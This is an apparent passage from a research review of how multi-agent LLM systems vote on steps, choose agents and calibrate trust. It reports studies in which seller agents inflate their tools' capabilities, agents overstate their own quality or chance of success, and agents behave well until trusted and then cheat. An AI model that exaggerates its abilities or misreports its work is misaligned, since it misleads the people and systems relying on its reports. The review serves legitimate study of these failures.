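These plans depend on how fast the providers are, and a slow provider may claim to be fast to get hired. Stein and colleagues therefore combine the hiring plan with payments that give providers no reason to lie about their speed. One way is to base payments on the outcome. Without A, the customer would hire B alone, for an expected welfare of 60. A receives what everyone else actually gains, minus 60. This is 40 if A finishes within five hours and 20 if either provider finishes later but in time. If neither finishes in time, A pays 80. After its cost of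 20, A expects to gain 4, the amount it adds to expected welfare.

Now suppose A is slower than B, with a 0.2 chance of finishing within five hours and a 0.5 chance within ten. If A claimed to be as fast as B and the customer hired it first, it would lose 16 on average. If it told the truth, the customer would hire only B, and A would lose nothing. But A's pay depends on whether B, as the backup, finishes in time, so truthful reporting is only an ex-post equilibrium, as in Porter and colleagues' delivery example.

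### Voting on every step of a long task

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has essentially no chance of completing a million steps without a mistake. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) address this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* by duplicating each step instead of the whole job. Their system, MAKER, repeatedly queries a language model for the next step until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.

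Suppose each vote is independently right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If it contains *a* wrong votes, it contains *a* + *k* right ones, so its probability is *p*ᵃ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ᵃ. Reversing every vote produces a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, with probability *p*ᵃ(1 − *p*)ᵃ⁺ᵏ. The second probability is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ times the first. Since every winning sequence has exactly one such counterpart, the wrong answer's total chance of winning is also ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ times the right answer's. One of the two eventually gets *k* ahead, so their chances add up to 1, and the right answer wins with probability:

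*1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)*

Sarmenta had derived the same formula in 2001 for volunteer machines. With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, voting gets a step wrong about once in a million times, so a million steps all succeed with probability 0.36. With *k* = 4, the probability rises to 0.99. The average number of votes per step is roughly *k*/(2*p* − 1), so raising *k* from 3 to 4 increases it from just over three to just over four. The required *k* grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

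Small steps are essential because a vote works only if the same correct answer keeps coming up, and a model is less likely to get a longer stretch exactly right. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, with *p* = 0.99 and a 95% target for the whole job, assigning 100 steps to each call would about double the cost of a million steps, and assigning 1,000 would multiply it by more than 10,000.

The researchers tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With more than five or six disks, leading models of the time usually failed to solve it in a single response. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the new position. MAKER discarded answers that were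 very long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. With *k* = 3, it made every move correctly.

The run took more than three million calls to gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Meyerson and colleagues measured several models' error rates on sample steps and chose this one based on the price of a call relative to its chance of success. They estimate that it saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more in total even if it had never made a mistake.

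The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each step has one right answer, which makes votes easy to count, and a short description of the position contains everything needed for the next step. A few lines of ordinary code could also solve the puzzle. Planning, writing and research rarely divide into steps like these. In a preliminary experiment, models also voted on how to break up a multiplication problem. They solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

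### When agents make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that votes are independent and equally likely to be correct, but some steps may be harder for a model than others. In a preliminary test, gpt-4.1-mini attempted 10,000 random steps twice and got none of them wrong both times, which suggested that its errors were independent. For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues would have expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two steps if all steps were equally hard. Without the strict filters for length and format, this happened much more often.

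One step took 18 rounds of voting. In the two wrong answers that the researchers print, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and made the same illegal move. But it described the resulting position differently each time, so MAKER counted them as separate answers. If the descriptions had matched, MAKER would have combined their votes, giving the right answer stronger competition.

A single bad step can ruin the job. Suppose that in a million-step task with *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, one step has a *p* of only 0.4 and the wrong votes all agree. The right answer then wins that step with probability 1 / (1 + 1.5⁴), or 0.16, and the job's chance of success drops from 0.99 to 0.16. Extra votes lower the chance further, because at *k* = 10 the right answer would win that step only 2% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, which could help if the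 wording causes the mistake.

Another remedy is to use different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much the models' mistakes differ. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on HuggingFace's leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on HuggingFace. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

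Models can be expected to agree on some wrong answers, because some are more plausible than others, but shared errors make a vote less reliable whatever their cause. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even across different companies and designs. A centre that picks the two most accurate models may therefore get less protection from the second than their separate scores suggest.

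A centre might accept an answer to a four-option question whenever two models agree on it. If each model is right 90% of the time, and they err independently and choose wrong answers at random, about 0.4% of the accepted answers are wrong. This rises to 0.7% if the models choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, as on Helm. It rises to 3.4% if they also tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong 5% of the time instead of 1%.

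Adding more models can't remove errors that all of them share. Suppose again that each model is wrong 10% of the time, but that 2% of tasks lead every model to the same wrong answer, while the remaining errors are independent. In the worst case, where all wrong answers match, a majority vote gives these error rates:

| Number of models | All errors independent | 2% of tasks mislead every model |
|---|---|---|
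| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.0% |

With nine models, nearly all the remaining errors in the last column are shared, so a tenth model would barely reduce them. The centre would do better to spend the money on a test that doesn't depend on the models' judgments, or on an agent that fails on different tasks, even if it is less accurate overall.

To study the effect of shared judgement when one acceptance is enough, Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that each use a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Part of that gap is legitimate because some applicants fit the job better, but 20 applications still gave a candidate far fewer than 20 separate chances.

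Shared errors also weaken the checks that a centre might use instead of a vote. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overstatement was often larger for models from the grader's own company. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each grader on questions with known answers, separately for every model it grades.

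## Choosing among language-model agents by claimed, tested and skill-specific quality

Duplicating every task takes a lot of extra work, so a centre with many language-model agents to choose from usually wants one good agent per task. The easiest information to get is what the agents publish about themselves. Two common standards for these listings are the Model Context Protocol, through which programs offer tools to agents, and Agent2Agent, in which an agent publishes a card that lists its skills. Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that these listings describe how to request a service but have no field for how often it works, what evidence supports the claim or how old that evidence is. An operator can also replace the model behind a listing without changing the listing.

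### When the highest claim wins

Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven reported their quality to within 0.02, and three exaggerated it by 0.35 to 0.45. The centre assigned 100 tasks under each of three rules:

| How the centre chose | Average quality of the work |
|---|---|
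| At random | 0.68 |
| Highest self-claimed score | 0.55 |
| Highest verified score | 0.95 |

When the centre assigned tasks by claimed quality, exaggerating agents won every task. An agent with a true quality of 0.55 that adds 0.45 claims 1.00, which beats an honest agent at 0.95. Adding more honest agents would not help, because the centre always picks the agent with the highest claim.

Choosing the agent with the highest claim is worse than choosing at random only if that agent is worse than average. In this pool the average was about 0.68 and the best honest claim about 0.95, so a below-average agent had to exaggerate by at least about 0.27 to win. If all the agents added the same amount, their order would stay the same and the centre would still pick the best one. Prakash's other simulations fit this reasoning. Choosing by claims was worse than random in ten of 36 settings, which varied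 the number of agents, the share that exaggerated and the degree of exaggeration. In most of these ten, at least 30% of the agents exaggerated, and by 0.25 or more. In the other settings, choosing by claims could still beat a random choice, but it never matched choosing by verified scores.

Prakash also ran ten reasoning tasks with real models: Claude Sonnet, the smaller Claude Haiku, and a copy of Haiku restricted to answers of one or two sentences. The restricted copy claimed the highest quality, 0.95. Sonnet graded the answers out of 10. Choosing by claimed quality always selected the restricted copy and scored 8.90. Choosing by verified quality always selected Sonnet and scored 9.30, the same as random choice. Ten tasks are very few, and the grader was one of the candidates. Prakash also wrote the false claim, so the test mainly confirms that choosing by claims selects the model with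 the highest claim even when that claim is false.

Prakash's remedy is to label each score with its source: the agent itself, the system's own observations, a trusted issuer or an outside benchmark. A centre can then discount or ignore agents' claims about themselves. But the "verified" scores in the simulation were the agents' true qualities, so the 0.95 result shows what perfect testing would achieve. Real tests contain errors and go out of date. Prakash also acknowledges that the proposal doesn't yet include a working system of trusted issuers.

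### When every seller exaggerates

Prakash decided in advance which agents would exaggerate, whereas Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, let language models write the claims. They took ten real data-collection tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, and ran each one in advance to find out which of 360 questions per platform it could answer. Each tool had a seller agent that saw a sample of the tool's real output and whose only goal was to get the tool selected more often. Buyer agents chose a tool for each question using only the tools' descriptions, which the sellers could rewrite before each of 19 rounds.

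Sellers built on all five models in the study came to claim data that their tools usually fail to return. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild, and the buyers' success rate never ended more than seven percentage points below where it started. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half of the data that a description promised was missing from the sample the seller had seen. These sellers also copied the most popular descriptions until the tools all sounded alike. Buyers then picked whichever tool came first in a shuffled list for 61–79% of the questions. Their success rate changed as follows:

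| Platform | Vendors' original descriptions | After the Gemini sellers' rewrites | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 88–89% | 29–31% | 28% |
| Instagram | 74–80% | 40% | 35% |

Buyers did about as well as they would have by choosing at random, because the tools' claims were nearly identical and so gave almost no information. They would have done much worse than random only if the weakest tools had made the most attractive claims, as happened in Prakash's simulation.

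The original descriptions worked well, since a buyer that always picked a suitable tool would have answered 98% of the Amazon questions. Claims can therefore be useful if sellers show some restraint. In a shorter rerun, the Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when their instructions included an extra sentence asking them to claim only what their tools return. But vendors write these instructions, and a vendor that wants more business may leave the sentence out. Tang and colleagues suggest that the platform, which can observe the tools running, should display a record of what each one returns.

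### Honest agents that expect too much of themselves

An agent can mislead a centre without any reason to exaggerate. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks from a collection called SWE-bench Pro. Other copies of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after seeing the finished code:

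| Model | Prediction before the work | Prediction after the work | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 61% | 27% |

A centre that chose the model with the highest average prediction would pick Gemini 3 Pro, the least successful model. The centre would then complete 22% of the tasks, compared with 28% if it chose a model at random. Payments that remove the incentive to exaggerate would not correct this, because the models had no such incentive.

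The centre could subtract each model's average overestimate, but calculating that average requires test results, which the centre could use directly to identify the best model. The correction also wouldn't show which tasks a model can do. When a model solved one task and failed another, the prediction made before the work was higher for the solved task only 53–64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions made after the work did slightly worse, at 51–58%, although the difference may be due to chance.

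Telling the reviewing copies to look for bugs lowered their average predictions by 13 to 15 percentage points, but the predictions were still 20 to 40 points too high. For GPT-5.2-Codex, predictions fell by about the same amount for working and faulty code, so the instruction made the model more cautious but no better at telling working code from faulty code.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports similar overconfidence in newer models that carry out tasks through a computer's command line. On a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded 73% of the time, and the much smaller Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 55% and 42% of the time. They overestimated their success by 13, 22 and 38 percentage points, which implies average predictions of about 86%, 77% and 80%. Ranking the models by these predictions would correctly put GLM-5.2 first, but it would put Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest, above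 Tmax-9B. On a task from another set, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

Some systems correct agents' confidence before using it. In *Agora* (2026), agents bid for parts of a reasoning problem, and the system adjusts the bids for overconfidence. Agora matched or beat other ways of choosing among the same models on five main benchmarks. The adjustment can fail on unfamiliar kinds of task, and the system may then have to fall back on the strongest agent.

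### One score per agent or one per skill

A centre that relies on past results has to decide which results count. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, compare a single score per agent with a separate score for each skill. An overall score draws on more evidence but hides differences between skills, while a skill-specific score may depend on only a few jobs. They express both, and the compromises in between, with one pooling formula:

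*estimate = (w₁n₁s₁ + w₂n₂s₂ + …) / (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …)*

For each skill in the agent's record, *n* is the number of attempts and *s* is the average result. The weight *w* sets how much those results count towards the agent's score for the skill the task needs, which always has a weight of 1. The formula gives one overall score if every other skill also has a weight of 1, and counts only results on the needed skill if the others have a weight of 0. Pooling in the narrower sense gives related skills a small weight and the rest none.

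Suppose a centre needs an agent for a payment task, and considers bill splitting related to payments but music unrelated. Two agents have these records:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 1 of 2 succeeded | 2 of 2 succeeded |
| Bill splitting | 18 of 20 succeeded | 6 of 20 succeeded |
| Music | 4 of 20 succeeded | 19 of 20 succeeded |
| Overall score | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Payments only | 0.50 | 1.00 |
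| Pooled, with a weight of 0.1 for bill splitting | 0.70 | 0.65 |

B has the higher overall score because of its success with music, and the higher payments-only score because of two jobs. With a weight of 0.1, 20 bill-splitting jobs count as much as two payment jobs, so A's estimate is (1 + 0.1 × 18) / (2 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.70. This is slightly higher than B's, so A gets the task. Whether that is the right choice depends on how well success with bill splitting predicts success with payments.

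Xia and Wang find that pooling beats both simpler scores only under three conditions:

- The agents must have different strengths. If one agent is best at everything, an overall score will identify it and has more evidence behind it.
- Each agent must have few results for each skill. With many results, the centre doesn't need to borrow evidence from other skills.
- The skills must be correlated, so that an agent that is good at one tends to be good at the other.

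In their simulations with 12 agents and four skills, pooling helped most when the agents differed strongly and each had only one result per skill. In that case, average regret was 0.107 with pooling and 0.176 when the centre used only results on the needed skill. When the skills were unrelated, pooling with fixed weights raised regret by 0.018. Setting the weights according to the correlations in the data avoided this increase.

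To see whether skill-specific scores matter for real agents, Xia and Wang analysed published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. Fourteen agents, built from older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, had attempted the same 168 tasks. Different agents were best at phone tasks, payments and music:

| Who gets each task | Average score | Tasks completed |
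|---|---|---|
| The best agent overall | 0.743 | 48.8% |
| The best agent for each app | 0.784 | 54.2% |
| The best agent for each task, chosen in hindsight | 0.933 | 79.8% |

The gain from choosing by app is small, and some of it may be luck. Xia and Wang chose the best agent for each app using the same results they then used to score the choice, so choosing by app could not lower the score. An agent is more likely to come first by luck when there are fewer tasks per app, and the gains were larger when there were fewer tasks. With about 24 tasks per app, the average score rose by 0.041. When they split the tasks by difficulty, leaving 9 to 12 per app, the gains were 0.059 to 0.089. On a harder set with about 48 tasks per app, the gain was only 0.010. Xia and Wang attribute the differences to how strongly the skills were correlated, and the data can't rule out either explanation. The comparison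 also used only each app's own results, so it doesn't show whether pooling results across apps would help real agents.

### When one skill says little about another

Pooling can give a badly wrong estimate when an agent has no results on the needed skill. The formula then relies entirely on related skills. If there is only one related skill, the estimate equals the agent's average on that skill, however small its weight, because the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out.

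In a test based on the AppWorld data, the centre chose an agent that had no ability in the required skill because it relied on evidence from another skill. Regret rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two skills were strongly correlated among the other agents, so setting the weights from the data didn't help. Prakash's labels wouldn't have helped either, because the good results were genuine and only the inference from one skill to the other was wrong.

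Xia and Wang's solution is to borrow no evidence from other skills when an agent has no direct results on the needed one. In the same test, this brought regret back to 0. An agent with very little direct evidence can still benefit from a strong record on other skills, although direct failures make this much harder. The rule also gives a capable newcomer no credit for related work, so someone has to try the agent on the needed skill first. Spot checks like Sarmenta's, which use tasks with known answers, could supply those first results.

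The analysis assumes that a program can check whether each task succeeded. For work such as translation or summaries, the centre may have only customers' opinions, and it then has to judge how reliable both the customers and the agents are.

### Separate records for different contexts

Results on a single skill can still combine very different kinds of work. For example, an agent may be good at fixing bugs in one file and poor at changes that affect a whole program. Qiao (2026), in *CADMAS-CTX*, describes a system that keeps a separate beta estimate for each combination of agent, skill and context. The context records how difficult the task is, whether its steps depend on one another and whether it requires tools. The system ranks agents by:

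*score = estimate − 0.5 × standard deviation*

The deduction favours agents with more evidence. Suppose one agent has succeeded in both of its two tasks in a context, and another in 35 of 50. If each starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, their estimates are 0.75 and 0.69, but their scores after the deduction are 0.65 and 0.66. An agent holding a task passes it on only if another agent's score is more than 0.05 higher than its own.

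In the actual system, each estimate starts from the agent's claims about itself, which carry little weight. An inflated claim matters less as results come in, but it can still influence which agents get the first tasks.

The deduction has the opposite effect to the bonus in UCB, the exploration rule that Choi and colleagues tested on language models. It protects the current task from an unproven agent, but makes it more likely that a good agent with an unlucky start is never chosen again. Qiao argues that regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, but this guarantee comes from results for rules that explore, and doesn't carry over to a rule that avoids agents whose quality is uncertain.

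#### How much contexts help

Qiao first checked whether the better of two models depends on the context. On 112 easy programming problems, GPT-4o solved 91.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 89.5%. On 88 harder ones, GPT-4o solved 38.0% and Claude 56.5%. The order reverses, but choosing the better model for each context would solve only 75.9% of all the problems, compared with 75.0% if Claude were given every problem.

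Contexts made a larger difference when the agents had different roles. Qiao tested the system on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, with two agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One specialised in quick local edits and the other in work across a whole program. The share of issues they resolved was:

| Method | All issues | Isolated issues | Issues with dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
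| One estimate per skill | 22.3% | 32.1% | 8.4% |
| Separate contexts, no deduction for uncertainty | 26.5% | 32.8% | 18.2% |
| Separate contexts with the deduction | 31.4% | 33.5% | 24.8% |

With a single estimate, the quick editor was also assigned work it couldn't do because it had succeeded on isolated issues. Using separate estimates for each context and deducting for uncertainty each contributed about half of the overall gain.

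On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, code and several steps of reasoning, the system answered 44.2% correctly. Using a single estimate per skill gave 38.1%, and AutoGen, a framework in which agents coordinate by conversation, gave 35.4%. Qiao reports the clearest improvement on the hardest questions, from 5.1% to 18.0%. But the paper seems to have swapped the numbers of medium and hard questions. It lists 54 easy, 25 medium and 86 hard questions, and with those counts the overall scores would require more than 100% accuracy on the medium ones. If only 25 questions are hard, the improvement on them is about three more correct answers per run, and most of the overall gain comes from the medium questions.

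Using more contexts can reduce accuracy. When Qiao divided the GAIA questions into 12 contexts instead of three, accuracy fell from 44.2% to 39.5% because each estimate was based on fewer results. The method also needs reasonably accurate context labels. For SWE-bench, a simple text rule identified the context correctly 85% of the time. With 70% of issues labelled correctly, the system still resolved 29.5% of them, but with 50% it resolved 21.8%, slightly fewer than with no contexts. For GAIA, the system used the benchmark's own difficulty levels, which a centre wouldn't normally have. Qiao also assumes that agents don't behave strategically, so the results don't show how well the system would work if an agent built up a misleading record.

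### A public record and a private threshold

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes rules for using reliability estimates to decide what an agent may do in a large network of AI agents and people. The paper contains no experiments.

In the proposal, reputation is an agent's public, verifiable history, while "trust" refers partly to a private threshold that each delegator sets according to the task. Two delegators can therefore agree about an agent's reliability and still make different decisions. Suppose a delegator gains 10 units from a success. If a failure loses 10 units, using the agent is worthwhile when its probability of success is above 0.5. If a failure loses 90, the probability must be above 0.9. A delegator would therefore use an agent with a success probability of 0.8 for the first task but not the second.

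An agent's public history can mislead if the agent accepts only easy work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with signed credentials for specific skills. The AppWorld and SWE-bench results give this idea some support, but the loss of accuracy with 12 contexts suggests that credentials can be too narrow. No study described here tests a shared public record with different private thresholds. In Qiao's system, each agent keeps its own records of its peers, and all agents use the same margin.

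An agent's authority would grow with its track record. An agent with little history would have to work under oversight and keep its transactions below a set value, while one with a strong reputation would work with little interference. An agent that passed on part of a task could grant only the permissions needed for that part, and a sudden drop in its reputation would cancel permissions along the whole chain of delegation.

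Small early jobs would let new agents build a record, unlike Xia and Wang's refusal to borrow evidence or Qiao's deduction. But an agent could behave well until its limit is high and then cheat. If an agent expects to earn 5 on each of 20 future jobs, being caught would cost it 100, so a limit below 100 removes the incentive to cheat. The limit no longer deters cheating if the agent can return under a new name.

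None of these studies varied an agent's authority according to its record. Prakash built software for delegation contracts that can specify a budget, a deadline and a maximum number of further handovers, but the experiments measured only the data and processing time the contracts added. The software doesn't enforce the limit on handovers, and an agent can misreport how many resources it used.

### Responsibility along a chain

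Suppose agent A gives a task to agent B, which passes part of it to agent C. A has no contract with C and may not be able to inspect C's work. In the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues, B checks C's work and sends A a signed record of the check along with the result. A then checks B's own work and whether B checked C's work properly. If C's mistake harms A, A claims compensation from B, and B can claim from C.

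In a long chain, a user can't be expected to know every agent involved. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for renewed authority. Accepting responsibility could be expensive. Mittal calculates that a chain of three agents, each right 85% of the time, produces a correct result only about 61% of the time. If an error costs the user 100, an agent that guaranteed the result would pay out 39 on average. That would give it a strong reason to estimate its partners' reliability carefully, but the guarantee protects the user only if the agent can pay.

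Each agent would deposit a stake before starting work to make sure money is available. The delegator could challenge the result within a set period by depositing a matching sum, and a panel of people or AI agents would settle the dispute. This resembles the fines in Porter and colleagues' scheme, but adds an outside judge for when the two sides disagree about what counts as success. None of the experiments with language-model agents described here tests firebreaks, stakes or compensation.

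The evidence about the checks on which the chain depends is discouraging. When Kaddour and colleagues asked models to review finished code in the ordinary way, the reviewers gave 72% of the failed solutions at least a 70% chance of being correct. Suvarna and colleagues had models pick the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task. At least one attempt succeeded for 85% of the tasks. A random pick succeeded 42% of the time, Qwen3.5-9B's own pick 54% and GLM-5.2's 65%. B may therefore honestly sign a statement that C's work is correct and still be wrong.

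Tomašev and colleagues propose repeatedly dividing a task until every part has a precise check, such as a software test or a formal proof. An agent's opinion of the work then matters much less. This suits programming better than open-ended research, where the parts may be just as hard to check as the whole.

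## Whether language models rely on partners as much as they should

A good estimate of a partner's reliability helps only if it leads to the right decision. An orchestrator may correctly estimate that an agent succeeds three times in four and still run an unnecessary check, or delegate a task whose failure would do too much harm. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether language models turn reliability estimates into the right decisions.

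### Decisions with a known best answer

The test has 324 scenarios, each with three decisions in a row. The prompt gives the partners' chances of success, the cost of each action, what the model will see afterwards and how the partners may change. A program can therefore list every possible outcome and work backwards from the last decision to find the action with the lowest expected total cost. That total includes the value of what the model learns, so the best action doesn't always have the lowest immediate cost.

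The scenarios cover 23 kinds of joint work, including delegation, conflicting advice, alarms, contracts, teaching and shared schedules. They also differ in how the model learns about its partners. In some, it sees the result of every job. In others, results arrive late unless the model pays for an audit. In still others, it has to choose between helping a partner improve and testing that partner.

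In one scenario, the model faces a small job of type X, then a job of type Y, then a large job of type X. Its partner is either strong or weak at each type, with a 0.7 probability of being strong at X and, independently, the same probability for Y. A strong partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. For each job, the model can delegate at no charge and see the result, or buy a backup that guarantees completion but gives no information about the partner. For the three jobs in order, failures cost 4, 8 and 12, and backups cost 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. After the first job, a software change affects only X. With probability 0.4, the partner's ability at X is redrawn, with strong and weak equally likely.

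Suppose the model delegates the first job and the partner succeeds. The model should then reason as follows about the last job:

- The chance that the partner was strong at X rises to 0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.875.
- After the software change, the chance that it is strong is 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725.
- Its chance of success is 0.725 × 0.9 + 0.275 × 0.3 = 0.735.
- Delegating therefore has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, which is less than 3.5 for the backup.

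If the partner had failed the first job, the same steps would give a 0.51 chance of success and an expected cost of 5.88, so the backup would be better. The result of job Y should not affect the decision, because ability at Y does not predict ability at X, so a model that sees the partner fail at Y should still delegate the last job.

The first job is also worth delegating because the model learns about its partner from the result. If the model bought a backup for that job instead, it would know less about the partner and would have to buy another backup for the last job, which would raise its expected total cost from 6.63 to 7.54.

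Chu and Huang count a decision as correct if no other action has a lower expected cost. They also measure regret as a percentage of the difference in expected cost between the best and worst available actions. In 36 additional pairs of prompts, a model makes a decision after each of two different histories. The best decision changes between histories in 31 pairs and stays the same in five, including one pair in which only the result of job Y differs.

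| Model | Correct decisions | Scenarios with all three correct | Average regret | Pairs with both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 962 of 972 | 96.9% | 0.2% | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 906 of 972 | 81.5% | 3.7% | 35 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 813 of 890 | 77.8% | 1.2% | 34 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 884 of 972 | 74.7% | 3.0% | 29 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 826 of 970 | 62.3% | 6.7% | 31 of 36 |
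| Qwen3.8 27B | 716 of 874 | 56.5% | 5.2% | 29 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 787 of 972 | 58.3% | 8.0% | 30 of 36 |

Some of these errors don't reflect the models' judgement, because unreadable answers also counted as errors. Each unreadable answer ended the scenario, which cut off at most two later decisions. DeepSeek never reached 82 decisions for this reason, so at least 41 of its 77 errors were unreadable answers. For Qwen, at least 49 of 158 errors were.

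### Typical errors

Several models reacted to evidence in the right direction but bought too much protection. In one pair of cases, a partner has worked under an ordinary contract, and its work either passes or fails a quality check. The model should keep that contract after a pass, but after a failure it should switch to a more expensive one that rewards performance. Gemini and Sonnet instead chose the performance contract after a pass and a guaranteed contract after a failure. Sonnet changed or kept its decision as it should have in all 36 pairs, but made both decisions correctly in only 31. A test that measured only whether models become more cautious after a failure would not have detected these errors.

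Models also paid for tests that weren't worth the price. In 74 scenarios, the model could test one of two partners before a change that might replace one of them. Testing was a mistake in 32 of these scenarios, yet Sonnet tested in 29 of the 32 and Gemini in 26, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested in none. The seven models bought 108 unnecessary tests in total, and 61 of these would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have led to a better decision later. In another scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and lowered later losses by only 0.046 on average. Models less often skipped tests that were worth buying. Haiku skipped 8 of these 42 tests, and Qwen skipped 5.

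Some models failed to learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, two advisers each recommend a shipping route. For the first shipment, reserving both routes has an expected cost of 1.837, and relying on one adviser has an expected cost of 1.860. But a model that relies on one adviser learns whether that adviser was right, while a model that reserves both routes learns only whether at least one worked. Over all three shipments, relying on one adviser costs 8.68 and reserving both routes costs 9.28, so paying 0.023 more for the first shipment saves 0.60 in total.

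In 15 scenarios, the best first action cost more at the time but taught the model something useful. GPT-5.6 Sol chose it in all 15, Luna and Gemini in 12, Sonnet in one and Haiku in none. Seven of the 15 had a matching version in which the model could buy the information as an audit. Sonnet bought the audit all seven times, but never chose the informative action in the ordinary versions of those scenarios. It overlooked the information it could get by dividing the work differently, even though it would pay for information labelled as a test. A model like this may settle on a partner too early, as models often did when they had to explore unknown peers.

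Sonnet also helped the wrong partner in an assembly task. For the same cost, help would raise one partner's chance of success from 0.55 to 0.775 or the other's from 0.69 to 0.8475. Sonnet helped the first partner, whose chance would rise more. But the later work depended more on the second, and the expected total cost was 12.4 with help for the second partner and 14.3 with help for the first.

### The cost of checking too much

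In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) studied unnecessary checks in a survival game. Four agents each solve one part of a password, and the team escapes if one of them submits the correct password. An agent can pay a coin to check another's part. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, but if nobody submits a password in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and Chen scripted the fourth either to be reliable or to fail in certain games.

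With a partner that never failed, four of the six models learned to check far less than copies of themselves with no memory of earlier games. GPT-5.1 made 0.4 checks per game, compared with 2.8 without memory, and Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.3, compared with 4.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of two smaller models, still made 5.7, compared with 6.2 without memory. It earned the least under every pattern of failures. In the games where the partner sometimes failed, 99% of Gemini's deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password. The size of this penalty depends on the game's rules, which punish hesitation heavily. Chen also didn't compare the models with a calculated best amount of checking, so the results show how they react to a partner's record but not whether they react by the right amount.

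The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. When the scripted partner failed in the first two games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its later checks at that partner. When the partner failed in games one and five, the share was 24%. Both records have the same number of successes and failures, so an estimate based only on those counts would be the same for each. But the stronger reaction isn't necessarily a mistake, since two failures in a row may mean that something has broken.

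### Models that receive the exact probabilities

A model might choose badly because it misjudges its partner or because it misuses a correct judgement. To separate the two, Chu and Huang repeated 24 scenarios and told the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partners, but not which action was best. Among 396 decisions where a model had the same history and gave a readable answer both times, the models corrected 18 errors and made 10 new ones when given the probabilities. Haiku corrected six errors and made five new ones.

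Most decisions were already right, which left little room for improvement. But the new errors show that a correct estimate in the prompt doesn't guarantee a correct decision. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found something similar when agents moved through simple grid worlds. Changes in the beliefs agents reported did not consistently explain changes in which action they preferred.

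Each model went through each scenario only once, so the results don't show how much its answers vary. The models also had no calculator or other tools, so some errors may be slips in arithmetic. The task is easier than ordinary delegation in one respect, because the models were given their partners' probabilities, which real partners don't come with. GPT-5.6 Sol's score shows that a model can make these decisions almost perfectly when it has the right information.

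### Knowing who is blocking a deal

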